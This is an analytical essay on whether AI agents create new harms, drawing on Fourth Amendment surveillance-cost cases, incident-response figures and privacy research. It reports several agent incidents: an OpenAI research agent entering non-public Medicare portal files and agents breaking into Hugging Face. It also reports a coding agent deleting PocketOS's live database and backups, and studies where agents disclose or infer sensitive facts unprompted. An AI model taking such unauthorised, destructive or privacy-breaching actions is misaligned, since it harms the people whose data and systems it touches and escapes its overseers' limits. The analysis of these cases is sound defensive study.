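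Supreme Court justices later applied the same reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a "search". Following a car on public roads had not counted, because anyone can see a car on a road. Then in *United States v. Jones* (2012) the police tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. The majority ruled narrowly that attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices also thought that tracking someone for so long invaded their privacy. Justice Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Without GPS, four weeks of constant surveillance would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have reserved it for unusually important investigations.

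*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this to mobile phones. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without getting a warrant. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recounts that *Carpenter* held this to be a search, partly because the police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements easily and cheaply. They did not have to choose a suspect in advance, since the phone company had already recorded everyone.

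In the *Jones* litigation, Judge Sentelle rejected the idea that many innocent observations could add up to a search. He wrote that a person's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and Lawfare quotes his conclusion: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." That would be right if privacy on the highway were a property of each sighting. On the cost argument, however, privacy was protected by the difficulty of collecting the sightings, which examining them one at a time would not reveal.

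### What tracking a suspect costs

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, try to turn this idea into a rule courts could apply. They start from legal scholar Harry Surden's theory of structural privacy rights, which holds that physical and technological obstacles make some conduct so expensive that people have something close to a right against it, although no law grants one. When technology removes such an obstacle, lawmakers can replace it with a legal one, such as a warrant requirement.

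To measure how much easier surveillance has become, one study estimated what it costs federal agents to track a suspect continuously. It put an FBI agent's time at about $50 an hour. The estimates exclude the costs of equipment and of reviewing the information afterwards.

| Method | Cost per hour, over 1 day | Cost per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
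| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper, one car and two agents | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company's records | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

A beeper is a transmitter that helps agents follow a car from a distance, but they still have to follow it. With GPS, they spend a few hours fitting and removing the device and pay a monthly fee of about $40. A month of tracking therefore costs 2.6 times as much with five cars as with a beeper, and almost 300 times as much with a beeper as with GPS.

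Bankston and Soltani propose that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less of what it was. This rule fits two Supreme Court cases. The Court had allowed the police to follow a car on public roads with a beeper, and five justices later objected to GPS tracking. But Bankston and Soltani admit that the choice of ten is "somewhat arbitrary", and any multiple between 3 and 290 would have separated the two cases equally well.

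The effect on scale is easier to defend than the exact multiple. After *Jones*, the FBI said that it had to turn off, or get warrants for, 3,000 GPS devices then in use. Following 3,000 people covertly would have taken 15,000 agents, at five to a target. The FBI had 13,785, too few even if they had all worked on nothing else, around the clock. A legal limit on watching that many people at once was unnecessary while the FBI had too few agents to do it.

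One objection is that this punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome better policing but want legal limits to accompany a radical increase in power. The same tension arises with agents. Firms deploy them to make work cheaper, but an agent that can easily find every contract that mentions a client can also easily find every email that mentions someone's illness.

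### Kerr's objection

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, is the best-known critic of thresholds of this kind. He accepts that courts should respond when technology gives the police new powers, and he developed the theory that they do, equilibrium-adjustment, which Bankston and Soltani build on. In 2012 he objected to the mosaic theory, which treats a technique as harmless in small amounts and as a search in large ones. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example of tracking a car for three months, which might require a warrant even if tracking it for three minutes would not.

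Kerr asks how anyone could apply such a line consistently. Suppose it falls at seven days. The police track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for three more a few years later. Have they tracked him for eight days, or for two short periods that don't count? If a device switches on for one hour a day over four weeks, is that 28 days of tracking or 28 hours? If state and federal investigators each follow the same person for five days, should a court add the two periods together? Kerr wants courts to treat a technique as always a search or never one, and to leave legislatures to regulate whatever the Constitution doesn't restrict. He predicted confusion, and after *Carpenter* some lower courts accepted the mosaic theory while others rejected it.

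The tenfold rule is based on costs rather than on days or on what the public expects of the police, but it still implies a time limit. GPS tracking costs about $240 whether it lasts an afternoon or a month. Tracking with a beeper costs about $200 to set up and remove, plus $105 for each hour of pursuit. On those figures, GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours. It becomes ten times cheaper than pursuit with five cars after just under nine hours.

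Bankston and Soltani say the right comparison is with the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means beepers. This settles the GPS case, but if two successive inventions each cut the cost of tracking by 80%, neither triggers the rule, even though together they make tracking 25 times cheaper.

Some replies to Kerr keep a threshold but try to give it a better basis. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) tentatively defends a line at about one week, pending better experiments. It bases the line on research on human movement, which found that where people are today is a good predictor of where they will be exactly a week later. A week of observations may therefore be enough to infer much more than the police saw directly. But the research did not test the inferences that matter most in court, such as whether someone is seeing a psychiatrist.

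*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of lower-court decisions after *Carpenter*, proposes basing the warrant requirement on the type of information police collect instead of how long they collect it. Police would then know before they started whether they needed a warrant, which answers most of Kerr's puzzles, though someone would still have to decide which types of information require one.

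### A difference in kind without a threshold

The Supreme Court took up the question of duration in *Chatrie* in June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained location data from Google for phones near the bank, including two hours of one suspect's movements. The government argued that two hours was too short a period for this to count as a search. Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, arguing that the suspect had chosen to switch on Google's location service and that the service had not greatly increased the government's investigative powers. He urged the justices not to rely on how short the period was.

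The Supreme Court rejected his conclusion and held that the police had conducted a search. But it refused to set a minimum duration, for reasons that resemble Kerr's. The majority asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request a whole morning's data, skip half an hour, and then request another six hours' worth. It worried that the government could draw on a record of everyone's movements. Choosing two useful hours from such a record is convenient for the police and does little to limit their power.

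So a court can treat a large change in degree as a change in kind without setting a threshold in hours or dollars. It considers what the technology lets someone reach rather than how much they took. A firm could likewise restrict any account that lets an agent search everything, without deciding how many files an agent may open before its work becomes a different sort of risk.

In practice, this brings the middle view close to the argument that agents inherit their risk from the access they receive, since both are reasons to tighten permissions. On the inheritance argument, the manager's old permission was always too broad. On the middle view, it may have been tolerable while only she used it, but it became dangerous when an agent could read the whole drive in an afternoon. On this view, a firm with limited time could start with the accounts it plans to give to agents and leave some untidy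 human accounts alone.

The legal cases cannot settle what a firm owes its customers or staff, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and a company that gives an agent access to its own files is not conducting a police search. The cases do show that the middle view is not just a compromise, since courts have used it to reach decisions that neither of the other views would explain.

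### How AI rules treat the question

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists features that help to mark a risk as systemic. One is high velocity, meaning that the harm can arrive faster than anyone can mitigate it. Others are that the risk grows with how widely the model spreads, and that the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse. These features don't describe types of harm, since a theft or a power cut could have all of them or none. The Code therefore treats the speed and extent of a harm as reasons to put it in a separate class.

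California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by comparison with human conduct. The law covers incidents in which an advanced model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. The clause rests on the assumption that existing criminal law describes the harms well enough, whoever or whatever causes them.

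The rest of SB 53's definition lists cyberattacks without comparing them to human crimes, and includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, which has no obvious equivalent among human crimes. The law therefore uses the equivalence argument for only some types of harm. It uses a test of degree, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, for how much harm is enough. The two approaches are consistent because a familiar kind of harm can still be large enough to need special rules.

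Both texts are aimed at the most capable models and at very large harms. They would not apply to one firm's misdirected salary spreadsheet.

### The tenfold rule applied to an agent

Suppose someone wants to read all 50,000 files that the sales manager's account can open and note which contain anything sensitive. At a minute per file, a person would need about 833 hours. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, that would cost about $41,700.

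AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, having the model read 50,000 files of about 2,000 tokens each costs $300. Writing a 100-token note on each file adds $75, for a total of $375.

The agent is therefore about 111 times cheaper, far beyond the tenfold threshold. It could do the whole job eleven times and still be just over ten times cheaper. The result depends more on how fast we assume the person works. Someone who skims each file in five seconds would finish in about 69 hours at a cost of roughly $3,500, making the agent only nine times cheaper.

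How much difference an agent makes also depends on the task. If a thief only wants files with "salary" in the title, the shared drive's search box already finds them with almost no effort, so the agent makes no real difference. It saves much more work when the thief would otherwise have to read the files to know what is in them.

On these assumptions, the expense of reading everything no longer protects the files. The calculation does not show that reading them does any harm, or that the harm is 111 times larger, as a claim about the size of the harm would require. Bankston and Soltani designed the tenfold rule for police location tracking and leave its use for data mining to later work.

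Surveillance also differs from many of the harms that agents cause because it is deliberate. Cost can deter a detective from following someone or an employee from going through a colleague's files, but it doesn't deter mistakes, because nobody decides to make them. It can still limit the opportunities for mistakes. The manager would never have paid an assistant to read 50,000 files before answering a client's email, so the assistant would probably not have come across the pay committee's spreadsheet.

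## Whether speed outruns detection and response

An agent that can read a whole shared drive in an afternoon may be finished before anyone at the firm has looked at the log. As in the earlier example of copied customer records, reach caps what speed can add to the loss:

loss before containment = the smaller of (rate of taking × time to containment) and reach

Suppose a firm needs 15 hours to contain an insider. That is realistic, since security chiefs in the Trellix survey reported by Pogorelec put detection at about seven hours and response at another eight. Suppose also that a person copies 200 customer records an hour and an agent copies 100,000. In 15 hours, the person would copy 3,000 records and the agent 1.5 million.

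| Records within reach | Time to containment | Person takes | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 hours | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 hour | 200 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 15 hours | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 hour | 200 | 5,000 |

Speed matters most when the account has wide reach. Given 15 hours, the agent takes 333 times as much as the person from a wide account, but less than twice as much from a narrow one. A person with an equally fast export script would take as much as the agent in every row.

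A quicker response helps only if it comes before the agent has emptied the account. The agent empties the wide account in ten hours, so a firm that cuts its response time from 15 hours to 11 saves no records. The agent empties the narrow account in three minutes, and a security team that relies on people is unlikely to respond that fast. A firm with the narrow account would do better to ask whether that account needs to open 5,000 records.

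The formula gives every record the same value, but real records differ in value. An agent that could tell which files mattered might do most of its damage in the first minute, and so might an employee who already knew where those files were.

### Two weeks of work in ten hours

A script can match an agent at copying a table, but many harms take a long series of steps, each depending on what the last one found. The best evidence on how fast agents do that kind of work comes from *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, a report on a 2026 ransomware case by Unit 42, a team of investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker used several AI agents to break into a company's network and take control of important systems in less than ten hours. Unit 42 compares this to the work of several coordinated teams of human specialists, which would normally take around two weeks.

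The attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. The agents carried out the steps, passed results to one another and changed their plans as they went, so people no longer had to do the slow part of the work.

The agents were at least eight times as fast if "two weeks" means ten eight-hour working days, and at least 34 times as fast if it means 14 days around the clock. Both figures are well below the hundredfold difference that the test of size requires. However, a firm that needs 15 hours to contain an intrusion would interrupt a two-week job near its start, while a ten-hour job would finish five hours before the firm could contain it. Even an eightfold speed-up can therefore decide the outcome if it makes a job shorter than the response time. Any further speed-up, say from ten hours to one, would make no difference to that firm.

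This case has limits as evidence. The two-week figure is an estimate by a company that sells protection against such attacks. The evidence that the attacker used AI comes partly from the attacker's own claim during ransom negotiations, though Unit 42 also found traces of AI use in the files left behind. The attacker was also an outsider. An insider's agent would start with legitimate access and could skip some of the work, so it might finish even sooner. Despite the agents' speed, an existing control on changes to important code stopped one part of the attack.

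Attacks have also become faster in general. *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (Milburn, 2026) summarises more than 750 incidents in 50 countries, in which the time attackers took to get data out fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. AI may have contributed, but the figures don't isolate its effect. They also suggest that many defenders were too slow before agents arrived, since a firm that takes 15 hours to respond would already have been too late to stop a five-hour theft.

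Tests by the security company DTEX come closer to the case of an insider. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports that researchers gave simple instructions to Claude Cowork, an office agent from Anthropic. In one test it summarised customer data into a draft email, and in another it packaged selected files for transfer. Preparing the data for removal took between 10 and 30 minutes. Alex Desmond of DTEX says that attackers needed a couple of hours for the equivalent stage six months earlier. An employee who wanted only a few known files could probably have attached them to an email faster, so the tests are better evidence of how easy the agent makes the job than of how much faster it is than a person.

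### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

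| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

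The agent's speed hardly mattered here. It seems to have needed about an hour, but an agent a hundred times slower would have finished in just over four days, still seven weeks before OpenAI recorded anything. The access ended long before anyone noticed it, so nobody could usefully contain it. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The government didn't notice by itself either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

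Under the formula, a defender who never notices an intruder loses everything the intruder can reach and chooses to take. In this case that was not much. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was separate from the main Medicare system and mostly held figures for researchers. Had it held patient files, the same 83 days of silence could have been disastrous. For comparison, the Cyprus Mail lists a 2024 cyberattack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, that exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people.

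In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and describes the episode as "a new kind of cyber incident". Reading files without permission is an old harm. The less familiar part is that the agent's developer, on the other side of the world, was best placed to notice it and then took 29 days to tell the victim. The developer had a record of the intrusion, which a human intruder's employer usually wouldn't have. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. He also said it was reviewing agent tests as far back as November 2025, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Immediate notification would shorten the time to containment far more than any realistic slowing of the agent.

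### Deletions that finish in seconds

Some harms are complete after a single act, which leaves nothing to contain. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of such a case at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds.

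Crane alerted Railway, which hosted the data, within ten minutes. That was 90 times faster than the 15 hours in the example, but still about 67 times too slow. More than 30 hours later, Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

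Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full. What had looked like the permanent loss of three months' records became a disruption of about three days. That was still bad for the people at the rental counters, but it was a much smaller harm, and the agent's speed did not account for the difference.

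Railway attributes the deletion to the agent's access and the lack of an undo. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used a key with far more access than the work required. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit such keys, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but that the site did not make the choice obvious. They agree that the deletion took effect at once. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the route meant for software had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay there too.

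The agent can still issue its instruction in nine seconds, but a 48-hour delay before the harm occurs gives even a firm that needs 15 hours enough time to respond.

*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a post by Prisma, which sells database tools, mentions two other cases like PocketOS: an agent that wiped a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, and another that deleted a database along with its backups. Other agent failures last long enough for people to step in. The exposure of user data at Meta lasted over two hours, and the outage at Amazon lasted 13 hours.

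### Fast harm without AI agents

People can also delete a company's data in moments. On 31 January 2017, a tired engineer working late at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a folder from the wrong server. He cancelled the command when he realised his mistake, but little was left by then. GitLab (2017) announced that it had lost six hours of data and that the site was back online at 18:14 UTC the next day. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimated that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Unlike PocketOS, GitLab could not recover all of its lost data. Going by these two cases, the state of a firm's backups matters more than whether a person or an agent gives the command.

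An automated system that repeats an ordinary mistake can cause large losses in under an hour, as happened at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, its trading system made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unintended positions and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fault to a technician who had not copied new code to one of eight servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

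Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees could see unwanted positions building up, but the monitoring tool could not stop the orders and fell behind as the volume grew. The account that held the positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate that positions accumulated that morning, Knight would have passed the limit in about one second.

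On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, which took some customers days.

None of the agents in the incidents above did damage on the scale of Knight's losses or CrowdStrike's outage, which counts against the idea that agents have brought a jump in speed that nothing prepared us for. The SEC had already taken the middle view of ordinary software in 2013, when it wrote that the speed of automated trading could "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" without proper controls. The rule that Knight broke dates from 2010 and requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market, a safeguard that doesn't depend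 on anyone reacting quickly.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because the software at Knight and CrowdStrike repeated one mistake, while the agents in Unit 42's case adapted as they went. If agents' speed does bring something new, it is more likely to be rapid adaptation than bulk copying or deletion.

### Whether speed gives an agent away

People less worried about speed point out that fast activity is noticeable and leaves a log. An employee who copies 200 records an hour may look like someone doing their job, but copying 100,000 an hour ought to stand out. Unit 42 says the agents in its investigation left recognisable traces, and advises defenders to look for bursts of requests, many logins at once and sudden use of AI models by unexpected accounts.

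If this is right, speed can work against the agent. Suppose the firm in the first example sets an alarm for any account that copies 1,000 records within an hour. The person copying 200 an hour never triggers it and takes 3,000 records before anyone catches them. The agent triggers it after 36 seconds, and if the alarm freezes the account at once, the agent gets only about 1,000 records, a third of the person's total. A thief could tell the agent to work more slowly, but at 900 records an hour it would take 13,500 in 15 hours, which is 4.5 times the person's total instead of 333 times.

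All of that depends on the alarm freezing the account. If it only notifies a team that needs eight hours to respond, the agent takes about 801,000 records, and instant detection saves a fifth of the archive. Knight's emails and the monitoring tool on its trading desk were alarms that only notified people. So were the warnings at Hugging Face, where Lorica notes that the security systems raised the right signals but staff were slow to escalate them. Lorica argues that a company can understand an attack perfectly and still lose if withdrawing an account's access takes three approvals and a meeting.

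The alarm also has to distinguish harmful work from normal work, and agents make that harder. When an organisation deploys an agent to read 100,000 records an hour, that volume is no longer suspicious. CyberScoop describes a similar problem with people, where monitoring can show that an employee has downloaded company files, but if they download sensitive files all the time, the record may not stand out when an agent starts using them. If the firm doesn't also keep the instructions given to the agent, investigators may be unable to tell whether it acted on its own or did what somebody asked.

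More logging is not always possible or useful. Pogorelec reports that the most common barrier to detection in the Trellix survey, named by 46% of respondents, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring. In the same survey, 79% said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. OpenAI had records of what its agent did to the Medicare portal, but they were mixed in with the records of billions of other runs, and the company did not examine them until it had a reason to.

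### Automated defence and its limits

The other reply is that defenders can use fast software too. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) claims that security teams using AI can contain threats "at machine speed", faster than an attacker can move. This is a vendor's description of what its customers might achieve, but some evidence supports the general idea. At Hugging Face, AI-assisted detection picked up the first signs of the intrusion. According to David Mytton's column in SC Media, the company then used AI agents to rebuild, within hours, a timeline of more than 17,000 actions, which was not practical to do by hand.

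Even there, the defenders faced an obstacle that the attacking agents did not. Hugging Face first tried AI models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting evidence of an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model running on its own machines. A firm that had not prepared such a model would lose time when delay does the most harm.

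Automatic containment also costs money when it is wrong. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, its software wrongly freezes each one on one day in 1,000, and each freeze costs $500 in lost work. The firm then has about one false alarm a day, which costs $182,500 a year. If one real theft happens each year, at 100,000 records an hour and a cost of $1 per record, each hour of delay costs $100,000 until the thief has taken every record the account can open. If the account can open a million records, automatic freezing pays for itself by stopping the theft about two hours sooner than a person would. But if it can open only 5,000, the whole theft costs $5,000, and the firm is better off letting a person check first.

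Firms that have given their agents wide access most need a defence as fast as those agents. Many will hesitate to install one, because freezing an agent can interrupt a great deal of useful work and because the software that freezes it also needs wide access. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, was to a security product that customers had allowed to change their machines quickly so that it could keep up with new attacks.

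Lorica suggests deciding before an incident which steps can happen automatically and which the security team may take without asking anyone. Unit 42 recommends automatic responses that withdraw an intruder's access everywhere at once, since an agent may have prepared several ways back in. Neither would have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Delaying permanent deletion is better protection, because the data can still be restored. A firm can also hold an agent's outgoing messages for an hour so that someone can check them, but it can't take back a salary spreadsheet that has already reached a client.

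## Whether combining data quickly makes a leak worse

The firm could have kept the agent away from the salary spreadsheet, but some leaks involve no confidential file. In OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out*, a hypothetical agent compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's and works out that an unannounced deal is under way. It then adds the line "the deal is moving" to an executive briefing for someone who isn't cleared to know about the deal. The agent had permission to read both calendars and never opened a confidential document.

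A companion piece, OODA Loop's *Your next insider threat doesn't have a badge*, describes a simpler case in which an agent reads a customer record, summarises it and emails the summary to an outside address. Each step passes its own security check, and only the sequence is harmful. A firm could block that sequence with a rule against emailing outsiders after opening customer records. No such rule would block the briefing, because writing briefings for executives is the agent's job. A check would have to detect that one sentence reveals a secret, and the firm may never have recorded that secret anywhere the check could access.

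Database researchers know a version of this problem. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* notes that hiding the sensitive part of a database may not protect it, since someone may be able to infer it from the rest. If a personnel database hides salaries but shows pay grades, and everyone on grade 7 earns the same, anyone who learns one grade 7 salary knows the others. Software can guard against a link like that once somebody has listed it, but nobody lists all the ways in which two calendars might reveal a merger.

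### Secrets made of unclassified parts

American security law has long recognized that combining pieces of information can make them sensitive. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on classified national security information, lets officials classify a compilation even if every item in it is unclassified. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), requires that the compilation reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists quotes nearly the same wording from an earlier order, and reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule because of the large volume of data the Navy sent and stored.

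The two calendars would meet both conditions if a merger were a matter of national security. Officials wrote the rule when the likely compilers were human analysts, so it is hard to argue that the calendar leak is a new type of harm.

One objection to the rule is that an adversary who can get the unclassified items can compile them too, so classifying the compilation protects nothing. On this view, officials should classify one or more of the pieces instead. A bank could do the same by hiding the legal team's calendar from the agent. That would have kept the deal secret, which supports the view that access determines the harm. But the agent then couldn't book the lawyers' meetings, and the bank would have to guess in advance which harmless items would reveal something sensitive when combined.

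The reasoning behind the rule is called the mosaic theory, a name the surveillance cases later borrowed. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traces how US agencies have used it to refuse requests for harmless-looking government records on the grounds that an enemy could combine them with others. According to Just Security, the government has done this increasingly often since the September 2001 attacks. Pozen accepts that the theory is basically sound, but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can disprove and that invite abuse. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

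The same caution applies to companies. Any file might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so the theory could justify restricting access to every file a firm has. It does not show how often people or models combine files in this way.

### Putting names to anonymous text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can infer personal attributes, such as location or income, from ordinary text. They concluded that models could do this at a previously unattainable scale, and that neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training was an effective defence. Inferring that a writer is a nurse in Leeds still leaves thousands of candidates, and newer experiments test whether models can identify the writer by name.

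Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. It therefore identified 67% of the users correctly (its recall), and 90% of its answers were right (its precision).

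| Task | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Name scientists from partly redacted interviews | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match film fans across different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older matching method, adapted from one that researchers used to identify Netflix customers by their film ratings, had a recall of only 0.1% on the LinkedIn task.

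Recall varies so much partly because some people reveal more than others. At 90% precision, the models matched 3.1% of the film fans who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Few people would mind a stranger knowing what they thought of one film. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, the Hacker News users were also easier to identify than most people, since those who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous.

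The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name. The same work could take a human investigator hours. Three hours at $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, would cost $150 per profile, roughly 38 to 150 times as much. Lermen and colleagues say the models lower the cost, but don't claim that they notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. This supports the middle view and counts against the claim of a new type of harm.

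Agents' advantage over older software can be smaller when the data is already tidy. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the hardest form of the Netflix problem, with very little information about each customer. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked data to particular people during harmless tasks without being asked to identify anyone, which is more worrying for an employer.

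### Conclusions nobody asked for

The experiment closest to the calendar example is in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates the problem with an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch companion recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

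Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks on this pattern. In each, a combination of tool results supports a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. These conditions are close to those in the American rule on compilations. A model chose among six tools, received fixed results and wrote an answer. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

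The models could do the work without disclosing anything. In one task, two of them had to check whether an anonymised record matched an identity file, and both saw the same results. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match. Qwen3-32B added that a marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome.

Qiao and colleagues designed the tasks so that every result the model needed also contained a piece of the secret, so the 88.6% doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary offices. They also tested only models, so the figure can't show that a human assistant would be more discreet. But a human expenses clerk would rarely see an employee's search history, and so would usually be missing one of the pieces. The agent had that piece because somebody had connected the agent to all four sources.

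Telling the models to include only what the task required helped only a little. Four models that reasoned before answering disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of tasks without that instruction and in 69.8% with it. Training one model to avoid such disclosures cut its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks.

An agent that withholds a person's name may still have worked it out. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 synthetic interviews using public information about real people, then asked models to identify the people described. On a sample of the interviews, instructions to protect privacy reduced the models' accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching. If the firm logs the agent's search results, the log now contains the name.

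### Who does the combining

Suppose an employee copies all 50,000 files that the sales manager's account can open and gives them to a competitor. At the prices used earlier, the competitor could have an AI model read and annotate them all for $375. It would get whatever conclusions the firm's own agent could have drawn from those files, and could combine them with what it already knew. A competitor without such a model might have left most of the files unread.

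AI's ability to combine data makes every leak worse, including leaks by people, because whoever receives a leak can run the same AI on it. This is the best reply to the claim that combining data makes agents a different kind of insider. Even old leaks get worse, since anyone who kept a stolen archive can run a better model on it next year.

The recipient of a leak may not need whole documents to learn private information. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to use both a company's private documents and the public web. A second AI model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to work out the company's private information. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in a retailer's online traffic in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. The second model can guess that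 the retailer's traffic grew by 15%. An employee who typed the same searches would give away the same fact.

The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks when the agent was a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training the agent only to answer better raised this to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. Training it to protect privacy as well reduced the figure to 6.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered something from the untrained agent's searches in 52.0% of a set of 100 tasks, compared with 38.3% for the original observer on the same tasks, though Opus also graded its own results. Gurung and colleagues describe the set-up as a stress test, because the observer saw every search in order with no other traffic mixed in.

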